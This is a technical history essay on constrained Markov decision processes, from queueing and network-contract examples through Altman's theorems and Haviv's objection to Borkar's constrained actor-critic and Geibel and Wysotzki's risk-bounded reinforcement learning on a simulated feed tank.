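The "hard constraint" in the title of Nain and Ross's paper is a limit on the average length of a queue. It is hard because no improvement in the other queues can justify exceeding it, as a large enough improvement could if the limit were only a weight in the objective. The queue itself may exceed the limit at any moment. In the example, even if voice always has priority, two or more voice packets are present 16 per cent of the time, although the average is only 0.67. Papers on safety often use "hard constraint" to mean a limit that a system must never break.

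Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, studied something closer to that later meaning. The total discounted loss must stay below a given value with probability one, not just on average. Piunovskiy turned this problem into an ordinary Markov decision process that dynamic programming can solve and gave a controlled queue as an example.

Some limits of this kind are impossible to meet on an ordinary link. An exponential sending time has no maximum, so even a packet that finds the link idle takes longer than 2.75 milliseconds about 6 per cent of the time. To guarantee that no packet exceeds that delay, the link in the flow-control example would have to refuse every packet. The number of packets in transit is easier to control, since a window of five never allows more than five. Lazar's solution uses this kind of strict cap to meet a limit on average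 delay.

These problems became standard examples of the constrained model. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2022), a paper on reinforcement learning, cites work by Lazar, by Hsiao and Lazar, and by Nain and Ross as examples. Its own limits are also on averages, and its opening example is a radio link like the one described earlier, except that the goal is to minimise power while limiting the average queue.

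### When an average is good enough

A limit on an average suits packets partly because there are so many of them. Chen, Walrand and Messerschmitt (1989), in *Dynamic Priority Protocols for Packet Voice*, report proposals for packets that hold less than 10 to 50 milliseconds of speech, and say that each person on a call typically speaks for 35 to 45 per cent of the time. If each packet holds 50 milliseconds and a caller speaks for 40 per cent of the time, one side of a three-minute call produces 1,440 packets. An average over that many packets describes what the caller experiences, whereas a factory with one dangerous machine may have only a few failures to average over.

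Each late or lost packet also does little harm, because speech can tolerate some distortion. Chen and colleagues think voice networks with low error rates do not need to resend packets.

Operators can also measure delay by stamping each packet with the time it was sent, but this requires the clocks at both ends to agree. Chen and colleagues describe a stamp that avoids this problem. It starts at zero, and every switch on the route adds the time the packet spent there, so its value on arrival is the packet's delay.

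According to the same paper, the longest tolerable delay for speech is roughly 100 to 600 milliseconds, but the exact figure is open to debate.

Operators sometimes limit the average delay as a proxy for the harm they want to prevent. De Waal studied a telephone exchange whose processor handles both call requests and operator tasks such as testing. The aim was to complete as many calls as possible, with an upper limit on the average time to handle a request and a lower limit on the share of operator tasks admitted. De Waal included the first limit to keep down the number of callers who lose patience and give up. By Markov's inequality, if the average is at most T, no more than a tenth of requests can take longer than 10T, so if callers wait that long before hanging up, at most a tenth of them will do so.

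This guarantee is weak for delays close to the limit. In the flow-control example, with an average delay of exactly 2.75 milliseconds and packets served in order of arrival, about 42 per cent of admitted packets take longer than the average and about 11 per cent take more than twice the average. Long delays also come in runs, because every packet that arrives while the queue is long has to wait. If a switch is congested for one second, a call with 50-millisecond packets can have 20 late packets in a row, and the listener may miss a word.

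A limit on average delay also ignores variation in delay, which matters most for voice. Packets leave the speaker at regular intervals but arrive at irregular ones. Chen and colleagues explain that the receiver restores the regular spacing by holding each packet until a set total delay has passed. A packet that arrives later than that counts as lost. The obvious setting is the shortest delay that keeps the share of late packets within what the listener can tolerate. If the listener can tolerate 1 per cent, everything is heard after a delay long enough for 99 per cent of packets to arrive, which can be far longer than the average.

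A simpler receiver adds a fixed delay to the first packet of each burst of speech and plays the rest at regular intervals after it. This changes the length of the silences between bursts. Chen and colleagues calculate the variance of this error as 2σ²(1 − r), where σ² is the variance of packet delay and r is the correlation between the delays of the first packets before and after the silence. The average delay does not appear in the formula, so a network that delayed every packet by exactly 200 milliseconds would preserve the length of every silence.

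The time-sharing solution for voice and data looks worse by this standard. If voice always has priority, 99 per cent of voice packets get through within 7.7 milliseconds. Under the linear program's solution, one voice packet in eight belongs to a cycle in which data goes first, and those packets have an average delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The policy gives these voice packets very poor service in order to meet the voice limit exactly and keep the data queue as short as possible.

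Chen and colleagues proposed a different order of service, sending first the packet that has already spent the longest time in the network. For a single queue with packets of equal length, they proved that this minimises the longest total delay and the variance of the delays among all orders that keep the link busy and finish each packet they start. All those orders have the same average delay, so a limit on the average can't be used to choose the best one for voice.

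Engineers knew this when they were solving the average-delay problems. *Performance Analysis of a Statistical Multiplexer Offered Integrated Voice and Data Traffic* (1987), a Bell Labs paper, notes that voice usually has a strict requirement on the tail of the delay distribution, the small share of packets with the longest delays. Altman and Shwartz also extended their method to the variance of a cost, which equals the average of its square minus the square of its average and so depends only on the state-action frequencies. If the cost is queue length, the controller can minimise how much the queue fluctuates while keeping other averages under their limits. Fluctuation in queue length is related to variation in packet delay but is not the same quantity.

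Keith Ross, who had written about the "hard constraint" with Nain, later worked on a limit that suits voice better. *Guaranteeing Statistical QoS to Regulated Traffic* (Reisslein, Ross and Rajagopal, 1998) describes a bound on the share of traffic that exceeds a delay limit as a natural requirement for multimedia. A constrained Markov decision process can include such a bound by counting each late packet as 1 and every other packet as 0, and limiting the total to a set share of the packets carried.

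Limiting late packets can take much more computation than limiting average delay, which doesn't require the controller to track how long each packet has waited. In a single queue that serves packets in order of arrival, the number already present determines a new packet's chance of being late, so the controller can apply the penalty for lateness when it admits the packet. When priorities change, that chance also depends on later arrivals and decisions, so the controller has to track each packet's waiting time. Five waiting packets are a single state if only their number matters, but they can be in more than 90 million states if each has waited between 1 and 100 whole milliseconds.

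## Altman's 1999 monograph: what it proves and what it takes as given

Real switches have a fixed amount of memory, but queueing theorists often assume that queues have no maximum length, as in the last example's voice and data queues, because this makes the formulas simpler. The assumption makes control harder to analyse, because such a queue has infinitely many states and a cost proportional to its length has no upper bound. The theorems in Derman's book covered only finitely many states. Altman and Shwartz extended them to queues in the 1980s, and the 1999 monograph grew out of that work.

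### From the Technion to the book

Altman and Shwartz submitted their general paper on state-action frequencies from the Technion in November 1988. Part of the research took place at AT&T Bell Laboratories. By 1993 Altman was at INRIA and publishing on questions the paper had left open. *Asymptotic properties of constrained Markov decision processes* (1993) deals with approximating long problems by short ones and infinite systems by finite ones. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) covers discounted costs with infinitely many states and actions. Altman (1998) worked out how Lagrange multipliers apply when the cost is totaled over the system's whole life.

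The book brings these subjects together in 256 pages. Its introduction surveys applications and solution methods. Part One covers systems with finitely many states, first with discounted and then with average costs, and ends with a chapter on controlling admissions and service at a single queue. Part Two extends the theory to infinitely many states and actions. Part Three covers approximation, including algorithms that replace an infinite problem with a finite linear program.

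### Costs as weighted shares of time

The linear program for the worn machine used the long-run share of time spent in each state taking each action. Altman uses a more general quantity, the occupation measure, which also works for discounted costs. With discount factor β, it is

ρ(x, a) = (1 − β) [ P(x₁ = x, a₁ = a) + β P(x₂ = x, a₂ = a) + β² P(x₃ = x, a₃ = a) + … ]

where P is the probability under the chosen policy. This is still a set of shares that add up to one, but early steps count for more. The discounted cost is again the sum of c(x, a) ρ(x, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in ρ. Each limited cost is linear in the same way. Only the balance equations change, because the starting point now matters:

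Σₐ ρ(y, a) = (1 − β) μ(y) + β Σₓ,ₐ p(y | x, a) ρ(x, a)

Here μ(y) is the probability that the system starts in state y.

If the owner in the three-state machine example always keeps a worn machine until it fails, the machine is failed in 10.7 per cent of periods in the long run, whatever its starting state. With β = 0.9, the discounted share of failed periods is 8.1 per cent for a machine that starts good and 12.6 per cent for one that starts worn. This policy would therefore meet a discounted limit of 10 per cent if the machine starts good, but not if it starts worn.

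The achievable occupation measures form a convex set, so any mixture, or weighted average, of two achievable measures is also achievable. For long-run averages, a controller can reach any such mixture by time sharing, as with the priority queues. Altman and Shwartz proved that the corners of this set, the points that are not mixtures of others, come from deterministic policies that always take the same action in the same state.

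This explains why every policy for the three-state machine lay on a straight line. The machine has only two deterministic policies, always keep and always replace, so the convex set is the line segment between them. A machine with more levels of wear has more deterministic policies, and its set has more corners.

If a linear cost has a minimum on such a set, it reaches that minimum at a corner, so without limits some deterministic policy is optimal. Each limit cuts the set along a flat boundary, and the best remaining point may lie on that boundary, between the original corners. In the machine example, the owner's limit of 5 per cent cut the segment partway along, and the best policy was a mixture of the policies at its two ends.

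If the theorem's conditions hold, the controller also does not need to remember the past. For any policy, there is then a stationary randomised policy with the same occupation measure, and therefore the same cost and the same value for every constrained quantity.

### What can go wrong with infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the long-run shares of time spent in each state can leave out part of the cost. Altman and Shwartz give an example in which the state number rises by one at every step and each step costs 1. The average cost is 1, but the system visits each state only once, so the long-run share of time in every state is zero, and the sum of cost times share is also zero. Similarly, the queue at an overloaded link keeps growing, and the share of time it spends at any particular length approaches zero.

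The tightness condition excludes this. For any small fraction, say one in a million, there must be a finite set of states in which the system spends all but that fraction of its time. A queue with no maximum length can still grow very long, but only rarely.

Proving tightness for every policy can be difficult, but Altman and Shwartz found that the unbounded cost that makes queues awkward to analyse can also help. If the cost rises without limit as the queue gets longer, a policy that lets the queue drift to infinity has an infinite average cost, so a search for the best policy can ignore it. In their queueing model, the average total queue is finite as long as the server is not overloaded and never idles while customers are waiting.

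Altman also makes much use of the uniform Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from some finite set of states. It is chosen so that it falls on average whenever the system is outside that set, whatever the controller does. On the radio link described earlier, a packet arrives in half of the slots and even low power succeeds six times in ten. If memory were unlimited, the number of packets would still fall by at least 0.1 per slot on average whenever any were waiting, so no choice of power levels could make the queue grow without limit.

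Tightness is not enough if costs grow too fast. In another of Altman and Shwartz's examples, the state starts at 1 and at each step either rises by one or drops to zero and stays there, each with probability one half. State x costs 2 to the power x. After t steps, the chance that the state is still rising is 1 in 2 to the power t, but its cost would then be 2 to the power t + 1, so this possibility adds 2 to the expected cost at every step. The long-run share of time spent rising is zero, so a calculation based on such shares would miss this contribution. The theorems exclude such cases by requiring uniform integrability, which means that extreme costs contribute little to the expectation at every step. Costs that grow like a power of the queue length meet this condition if very large bursts of arrivals are rare enough.

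Even a one-state system may have no best stationary policy if it has infinitely many actions. If action a costs 1 + 1/a, every stationary policy has an average cost above 1, but a controller that takes actions 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn has a long-run average cost of exactly 1. When each state has finitely many actions and the other conditions hold, Altman and Shwartz prove that an optimal stationary policy exists if at least one policy meets the limits.

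The definition of a long-run average also matters for the constraints, because the running average of some policies never converges. A controller could alternate between two actions in blocks, each far longer than everything before it. At the end of each block, the action just used makes up nearly all of the history. If a constraint applied to the lowest level that the running average keeps returning to, this controller could seem to meet two incompatible constraints at once. Altman and Shwartz therefore apply each constraint to the highest level that the average keeps returning to.

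### How many coin tosses the limits require

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied a system with finitely many states and a single limit. They used long-run averages because communication systems handle many messages in a short time, and their examples of limits include how often a system may crash. They proved that if some policy stays strictly within the limit, there is an optimal policy that either never randomises or tosses a biased coin at each step to choose between two deterministic policies. They strengthened this result in a note added in proof, stating that the two policies need to differ in only one state.

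Keith Ross (1989) then extended the result to several constraints in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proving that a problem with K constraints never needs randomisation in more than K states.

The reason is that a linear program with a solution has one in which the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of independent equations and active limits. With N states, the balance equations and the requirement that the shares add up to one give N independent equations, because one balance equation follows from the others. The K limits bring the total to N + K. Each state that the system keeps visiting needs at least one action with a positive share, so if it keeps visiting all N, at most K positive shares are left for additional actions. The three-state machine had one limit and four positive shares, one each for good and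 failed and two for worn.

This makes the controller easier to build. A switch with limits on loss, delay and throughput might have millions of states, but its control program would need a random choice in at most three of them. Borkar (1994), in *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints*, proved the same bound for infinitely many states under very general conditions, and Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved a similar one for discounted rewards. Ross also showed that, with a single limit, a controller can avoid randomness by taking the two actions in a fixed rotation.

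### Finding the price that matches a limit

Beutler and Ross found their optimal policy with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. For a trial value of λ, they subtracted λ times the cost from the reward and solved the resulting ordinary MDP by dynamic programming. They proved that the cost of the best policy never increases as λ rises, so one can raise λ until the cost no longer exceeds the limit. If the cost jumps past the limit at that value, a mixture of the policies on either side of the jump meets the limit exactly, as it did with the two priority orders.

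Always keeping a worn machine leaves it failed in 10.7 per cent of periods, and always replacing it leaves it failed in none. To reach 5 per cent, the policy must keep a worn machine with probability 65 per cent. Calculating the probability in proportion, as 5/10.7 or 47 per cent, would leave the machine failed in only 3.1 per cent of periods, because the choice also changes how much time it spends worn. Beutler and Ross warn against this proportional calculation in a footnote.

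With several limits, the same method uses one price for each. The combined objective, or Lagrangian, is

L(π, λ) = C(π) + Σ λ_k [ D_k(π) − V_k ]

For any fixed nonnegative multipliers, the smallest value of L over all policies is a lower bound on the optimal value of the constrained problem, because any policy within the limits makes every bracket in L zero or negative. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the highest lower bound. On the three-state machine, with C as the replacement rate and a 5 per cent limit on failures, the bound is 3/28 + (2/35)λ for λ up to 5/9 and 1/6 − λ/20 above that. It peaks at λ = 5/9, where it equals 5/36, the same replacement rate that the linear program found.

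There is no duality gap when the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same optimal value. With finitely many states and actions, this equality follows from the general theory of linear programming. Altman proved it for infinitely many states and total costs in two settings: models that eventually stop and models with uniform Lyapunov functions. Someone who cannot solve the linear program can therefore adjust the Lagrange multipliers, solve an ordinary MDP each time, and still find the optimal cost.

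Beutler and Ross identified an exception, which arises when a limit can be met exactly but no policy can stay below it. Suppose a transmitter can choose any power a between 0 and 1, which brings a benefit of a and causes interference of a². If the limit on interference is zero, the only permitted power is zero. But at any price λ per unit of interference above one half, the best power is 1/(2λ), which is still positive. A price of 1,000, for example, gives a power of 0.0005. No finite price brings the interference down to zero, so an owner who wants none has to forbid transmission instead of charging for interference.

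Total costs suit tasks that end, such as getting a packet to its destination. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, gave conditions under which the linear program and the constrained problem have the same optimal value. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* extends the linear program to systems that may never stop under some policies, as long as every step has a strictly positive cost, and applies it to routing.

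### Replacing an infinite queue with a finite one

A computer cannot solve a linear program with infinitely many unknowns, but it can solve the finite problem that results from cutting the queue off at some length N. Altman gives several algorithms of this kind. A later paper, *Finite-state approximations to discounted and average cost constrained Markov decision processes*, proves that the optimal value of the finite problem approaches that of the original as N grows.

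How long the finite queue must be depends on the load. The combined voice and data queue from the earlier example has 0.8 arrivals per millisecond and an average of 4 packets. A model that turns packets away at a maximum length gives the following averages:

| Maximum length in the model | Average number of packets |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.97 |
| 20 | 3.80 |
| 50 | 3.999 |
| No maximum | 4 |

Suppose an engineer must keep the average queue below 3. In the model with ten places, the link appears to comply, but its true average is 4. Cutting off long queues removes the states with the highest costs, so a crude approximation is likely to underestimate the average cost and can hide a violation. Convergence guarantees that the error disappears as N grows, but the engineer still has to check that a particular N is large enough.

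### Haviv's objection

In an ordinary MDP, a single policy can be optimal from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post for machine-learning readers that draws on Altman's theorems, calls this property interesting and important. It is closely related to Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming. Under this principle, whatever state an optimal policy has reached, the rest of the policy is optimal from that state.

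Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed with an example that a limit on an expected frequency can violate this principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, retell the example in detail. A system starts in state x. With probability one half it enters a set of states it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it goes to state y, where the controller makes the only decision. Action a earns $10 per step forever, with 5 per cent of the time spent in bad states, and action b earns $20 per step forever, with 10 per cent. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 per cent.

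| Action at y | Income per step | Time in bad states, starting from y | Expected time in bad states, starting from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $10 | 5% | 12.5% |
| b | $20 | 10% | 15% |

A controller who starts at y should choose b, which earns more and stays within the limit. One who starts at x must plan to choose a at y, because b would bring the expected share to 15 per cent, above the limit. But once the system reaches y, it can no longer take the first branch, and the 20 per cent that would have occurred there was the only reason to give up the extra $10.

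Chong and colleagues show that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. The possibility of the first branch uses up part of the allowance, leaving a limit of 5 per cent at y, which only action a satisfies. They concede that Haviv would probably not accept this answer, since a limit arguably should not depend on what might have happened earlier.

Their lottery example makes the adjusted limit look worse. A person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30 per cent. Without a lottery win, this person can keep the share to 20 per cent by living carefully. After a win, the person can either save the money or squander it. If the chance of winning is one in a thousand, even being broke all the time after a win raises the expected share only from 20 to 20.08 per cent. Because winning is so unlikely, the limit allows winners to squander everything.

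Haviv recommended sample-path constraints, which require the long-run frequency to meet the limit with probability one. A policy then meets the limit from the start only if it also meets it from every state it can reach. This fixes the lottery example, because a winner who squandered the money would exceed the limit. But in Haviv's own example, half of all runs spend 20 per cent of their time in bad states whatever the controller does, so no policy satisfies the constraint. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the parts of the system that the controller's decisions affect. At y, that means applying the 12.5 per cent limit to the outcomes of a and b, which makes b the right choice.

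Whether the original limit is a mistake depends on its purpose. If a company runs a thousand such systems and has promised a regulator an overall rate of 12.5 per cent, it needs to choose action a in the lucky half to make up for the unlucky half. But if the promise is to the people who live beside each system, choosing a in the lucky half doesn't help those in the unlucky half, who face 20 per cent under either action.

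With long-run averages, this problem arises only in a system that can become trapped in different groups of states. If the owner always replaces a machine eventually, or a queue keeps emptying, the long-run average is the same from every starting state. Under a stationary policy, a limit on the expected average is then equivalent to a limit on the sample-path average. With discounted costs, the problem can arise even for the three-state machine. Under the 10 per cent limit on the discounted failure share, the best policy for a new machine is always to keep it until it fails. For an owner who starts with a worn machine, the same policy gives a discounted failure share of 12.6 per cent, which exceeds the limit.

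Some limits apply to each action separately and can be enforced without the theory of constrained MDPs. Zadorojniy and Shwartz mention limits on both the average and the peak power of a transmitter. The designer can enforce the peak limit by removing every setting above it from the list of actions, so no run of the system will exceed it. The average limit needs the theory.

### What the theorems require and what a network contract supplied

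The theorems place few conditions on the costs. Each d_k must assign a number to every state and action, and these numbers must be bounded below or satisfy the integrability condition. V_k can be any constant. The proofs hold whether d_k counts lost packets, injuries or the times the queue length is odd.

A cost can represent only harm that adds up over time, and its value at each step can depend only on the current state and action. Ten delays of one millisecond therefore count the same as one delay of ten milliseconds. If the single long delay is worse, the state must include the length of the wait. If harm depends on something outside the state, no choice of d_k can represent it.

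In communication networks, a contract could supply the missing content. Altman's survey of these networks describes four service classes in ATM. Constant bit rate and variable bit rate came with the contracts described earlier, in which the network guaranteed bounds on such quantities as loss and delay while the user kept to agreed limits on average rate, maximum rate and bursts. Available bit rate had a weaker arrangement, in which the network regularly signalled a permitted rate to each sender and could keep losses within set bounds as long as the sender kept to that rate. Unspecified bit rate came with no guarantees.

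The contract for a guaranteed session set d_k and V_k before any mathematical analysis. If the contract limited loss, d_k counted lost data, which both sides could in principle measure, and V_k was the agreed bound. The network operator did not need to know whether the data was a film or a bank transfer, because the user had already decided how much loss was tolerable.

The user's side of the contract, which limited the traffic, was just as important to the model. Delay rises so steeply near a link's capacity that no operator could promise a bound on it without some control over the traffic. The limits also gave the engineer some information about the transition probabilities, which depend on how packets arrive. But an average rate, a maximum rate and a bound on bursts do not determine a full probability distribution, so the engineer still had to assume one, and the calculated optimum depended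 on that assumption.

The ATM bounds were meant to hold throughout a session, whereas a CMDP constrains an expectation, often over an infinite horizon. A network could therefore meet its constraint and still break its contract with a user whose short call coincided with a burst of other traffic. An engineer could allow for this by setting V_k well below the contractual bound, but the CMDP theorems do not determine how far below.

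Small errors in a measured cost or an estimated probability matter less. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, established conditions under which the optimal value and control are stable when the costs, the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. The three-state machine is stable in this sense. If the true chance that a worn machine fails is 0.33 instead of 0.30, an owner who follows the policy calculated for 0.30 will have a failed machine in 5.3 per cent of periods instead of 5. The owner can also detect the error by counting failures, then recalculate the policy. If failures also injure people and the owner records only the machine's condition, the failure count can match the limit exactly while the number of injuries remains unknown.

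## From adaptive network control to reinforcement learning

An owner who counts failures and recalculates the policy is learning from experience by hand. In the 1980s, engineers rarely knew a network's traffic rates in advance, so they looked for ways to make its controller do this automatically while the network carried traffic.

### Estimating the traffic while controlling it

A policy can depend heavily on those rates. In the voice and data example, the operator kept the average number of voice packets at 1 by giving voice priority 7/8 of the time. That calculation assumed that each kind of packet arrived at a rate of 0.4 per millisecond. If both rates are actually 0.45, the same policy would leave an average of 1.74 voice packets in the queue, and voice would need priority 97.5 per cent of the time to meet the limit.

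Shwartz and Makowski (1985), in *An Optimal Scheme for Two Competing Queues with Constraints*, studied voice and data sharing a noisy channel under a long-run limit. They found an optimal policy with a simple structure and a way to run it without knowing the traffic statistics in advance. Their recursive algorithm corrects its last setting after each observation instead of recomputing it from all the data. On the link above, a recursive rule could subtract 1 from the number of voice packets present and change voice's share of priority by a small multiple of the result. The share would then settle where the average number of voice packets is 1, whatever the arrival rates, if such a share exists.

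A University of Maryland report the following year, Ma, Makowski and Shwartz's *Estimation and Optimal Control for Constrained Markov Chains* (1986), reviewed the known results on constrained Markov decision processes and explained that applying them raises problems of parameter estimation. Its constraints represented performance requirements, and its examples were queues. *Stochastic Approximations for Finite-State Markov Chains* (1987), by the same three researchers, added that a controller may need online estimates even when the engineer knows every parameter, because the optimal setting can be too hard to compute. Ma's dissertation, *A Simple Problem of Flow Control*, maximised throughput under a limit on the average holding cost. The best policy is again a threshold policy, but the threshold depends on the model's parameters, so Ma studied adaptive versions that find it during operation.

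The Maryland report came out thirteen years before Altman's monograph, and Shwartz later worked on the same problem with Altman at the Technion. In *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains* (1991), Altman and Shwartz treated all the transition probabilities of a finite system as unknown. They gave two adaptive policies that are optimal under the constraints and applied the theory to several queues competing for one server. A companion paper, *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains: Criteria and policies* (1991), showed that a controller that starts without knowing the probabilities can achieve the same long-run cost as one that knows them from the start.

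Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020) describe an early method of this kind in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*. The controller estimates the transition probabilities from the data so far, computes the best policy as if the estimates were exact, and repeats this as more data comes in. It also occasionally takes random actions, because it cannot learn the effects of an action it never tries.

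The estimated problem may have no solution even when the real one does. Suppose the average number of voice packets is limited to 0.7. At the true arrival rate of 0.4, always giving voice priority meets the limit, with an average of 0.67. But if the controller estimates the rate at 0.42, it calculates a minimum average of 0.72, so no policy appears to meet the limit. Singh and colleagues point out that the estimated problem can remain without a solution for arbitrarily long periods.

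The cost functions stayed fixed throughout this work. The controller did not have the packet arrival rate, but it did have the cost function, which counted each waiting packet as 1.

The guarantees were also about the long run. Altman and Shwartz proved that, under their conditions, average costs depend only on the policy's limiting behaviour, so a controller can make mistakes while it gathers data without affecting those averages. For the same reason, the theorem does not limit the harm done while the controller is learning.

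### Borkar's actor-critic algorithm

*An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) brought the constrained problem into reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic estimates the future cost from each state, and the actor uses those estimates to improve the policy. Neither requires the transition probabilities. Borkar added a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which the algorithm also updates over time.

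For a given λ, each step has a combined cost of c(x, a) + λd(x, a). In a standard version of the algorithm, the controller takes action a in state x, observes the next state y and computes

δ = c(x, a) + λd(x, a) − m + h(y) − h(x)

Here m is a running average of the combined cost, and h(x) is the critic's estimate of how much extra cost to expect when starting from x. A positive δ means that the step turned out worse than the critic expected. Three updates follow:

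1. The critic changes h(x) by αδ, where α is the largest of the three step sizes.
2. The actor makes action a slightly less likely in state x if δ is positive and slightly more likely if it is negative, with a smaller step size β.
3. The multiplier changes by the smallest step size, η, according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(D − V))

where D is the measured average of the limited cost and V is its budget. The multiplier rises while D exceeds the budget and falls while D is below it, but never goes below zero. The latest charge d(x, a) can stand in for D, because η is so small that λ averages over many steps anyway.

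Borkar's analysis uses the envelope theorem from mathematical economics, which explains why such a simple update works. The theorem shows that the slope of the minimum combined cost with respect to λ is D − V, even though changing λ also changes the best policy. On the three-state machine with a 5 per cent failure limit, the dual bound for λ below 5/9 was 3/28 + (2/35)λ. Its slope of 2/35, or about 0.057, is the failure rate of 10.7 per cent minus the 5 per cent limit. The update therefore moves λ in the direction that increases the dual bound.

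Suppose the owner of this machine starts with λ = 0 and η = 1, measures the failure rate over 1,000 periods before each update, and always uses the best policy for the current λ. At first that policy is to keep a worn machine until it fails, so λ rises by about 0.057 with each update and passes 5/9 at the tenth. By then the machine has been in a failed state for about 1,070 of 10,000 periods, compared with the 500 allowed by the limit. λ then oscillates around 5/9, and the owner switches between always keeping and always replacing worn machines. The owner keeps them in about 7 of every 15 1,000-period blocks, so the failure rate averages 5 per cent, although neither policy has that rate. With η = 0.1, λ oscillates less but takes 98 updates to reach 5/9.

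For the algorithm to converge, each part must change so slowly that it is effectively fixed while the faster parts adjust. One choice for the step sizes at step n is α = 1/n^0.6, β = 1/n^0.8 and η = 1/n. After a million steps, each is about 16 times smaller than the one before, and the ratio keeps growing. The sum of each sequence is infinite, so the estimates can move any distance, but the sum of the squares is finite, so the effect of random errors eventually vanishes. The controller must also keep trying every action in every state. Some policy must stay strictly within the limit, or λ may grow forever. On the voice and data link, for example, no order of priority can meet a voice limit of 0.5, so D − V is always at least 0.17 and λ grows without bound.

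These conditions guarantee only long-run behavior. According to Singh and colleagues, the multiplier scheme has no bound on how much worse than optimal the controller does in a finite time, and the loss may be large. Their own algorithm learns the transition probabilities and accounts for the uncertainty in its estimates. They proved that the amount by which its expected total cost over T steps exceeds the budget grows no faster than roughly T to the power 2/3. The bound on the average excess per step therefore falls by about a factor of ten when the controller runs a thousand times as long. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024), Panda and Bhatnagar later showed how long a three-speed method takes to get close to a policy that small changes no longer improve, though that policy need not be the best one.

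It is unclear whether Borkar drew on Altman. The MaRDI portal, a catalogue of mathematical research, lists sixteen works cited in Borkar's paper but names only six, none of them by Altman.

To control a system by solving a linear program, a designer has to supply the value of d for every state and action. An actor-critic algorithm needs only one number for d after each step. That number can come from a sensor or a human observer, even if nobody can write down a formula for d, but the algorithm does not check whether it measures the right thing.

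### Danger as a cost of zero or one

Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, had already used a constrained Markov decision process for dangerous systems. These systems have "fatal states", and Geibel looked for the best policy that keeps the probability of entering one below a threshold the user chooses. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, developed the method and tested it on a simulated chemical plant.

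Geibel and Wysotzki begin with a plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to subtract the cost of an explosion from the yield when human lives are at stake. Derman had similarly avoided assigning a cost to failures. Geibel and Wysotzki also object on practical grounds that a designer who uses a large penalty does not know how much risk will remain.

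They turn danger into a cost by assigning each run a cost of 1 if it ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. The expected cost then equals the probability of an error. If 3 runs in 100 end in an error, for example, the average cost is 0.03. A limit on the expected cost is therefore a limit on the probability of an error.

Geibel and Wysotzki call this charge a "cost signal". This is a clear case of "cost" meaning danger in the reinforcement-learning branch of this work, but it has not been shown to be the first. Derman bounded the probability of failure in 1963, and Geibel's 2001 paper already treated risk as a second criterion in a constrained model. Geibel and Wysotzki also mention a 1998 proposal by Fulkerson, Littman and Keim to find the lowest-cost plan that reaches its goal with a required probability. There the limit was on safety, and "cost" meant the expense of the plan.

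The shift from constraining cost to constraining danger doesn't seem to have come from Altman's monograph. Geibel and Wysotzki cite it once, as an example of dynamic programming for constrained problems that requires a known model and does not extend to continuous states. Their own algorithm learns without the transition probabilities. The designer chooses the error states, and the user chooses the acceptable risk, ω.

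The learner estimates the value V and the risk ρ of each action and maximises ξV − ρ, where ξ is a weight. It starts with ξ = 0, which gives the policy with the lowest risk it can find, and increases ξ until the risk exceeds ω, the user's limit. If both criteria use the same discount factor, this is equivalent to subtracting a penalty of 1/ξ for each error. The learner finds this penalty by trial, lowering it as ξ increases, whereas Borkar's multiplier usually starts near zero and rises as violations accumulate.

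Geibel and Wysotzki consider only policies that never randomise, for efficiency and predictable behaviour, so their method may miss the best policy.

### The feed tank experiment

The simulated plant has a tank that collects liquid and feeds it to a distillation column, which separates two substances. The column works best with a steady flow of 0.8 units. At each of 16 time steps, the controller chooses one of 21 flow rates between 0.55 and 1.05, and tries to minimise the sum of the squared differences from 0.8. In the first version of the problem, an error occurs if the tank level, which starts at 0.4, goes below 0.25 or above 0.75.

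The inflow is random, and its average falls from 1.8 at the start to 0.2 later. If the controller kept the outflow at 0.8, the level after four steps would average 0.74 and would be above 0.75 in about 30 per cent of runs. A safer controller has to let more liquid out early, which disturbs the column.

Li and colleagues had solved this version in 2002 with an analytical method that assumed linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki trained two kinds of controller. One fixes all its flow rates in advance, as the solution by Li and colleagues does, and the other reacts to the tank level. They trained each kind ten times and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 simulated runs. The table gives the total squared difference from the ideal flow, so lower is better.

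| Controller | 20% risk allowed | 10% risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, flows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, flows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller that reacts to the level did best, but it used information that the other two did not. When both methods fixed the flows in advance, learning did better at 20 per cent risk and worse at 10 per cent. The main advantage of learning is that it does not need the assumptions about dynamics and inflows.

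In the harder version, the concentrations of the two substances also had to stay within set ranges, and the inflow concentrations were not normally distributed. The lowest risk the learner achieved was 6.2 per cent, so it could not have met a 5 per cent limit. Geibel and Wysotzki expected more measurements, such as the inflow rates, to reduce this risk.

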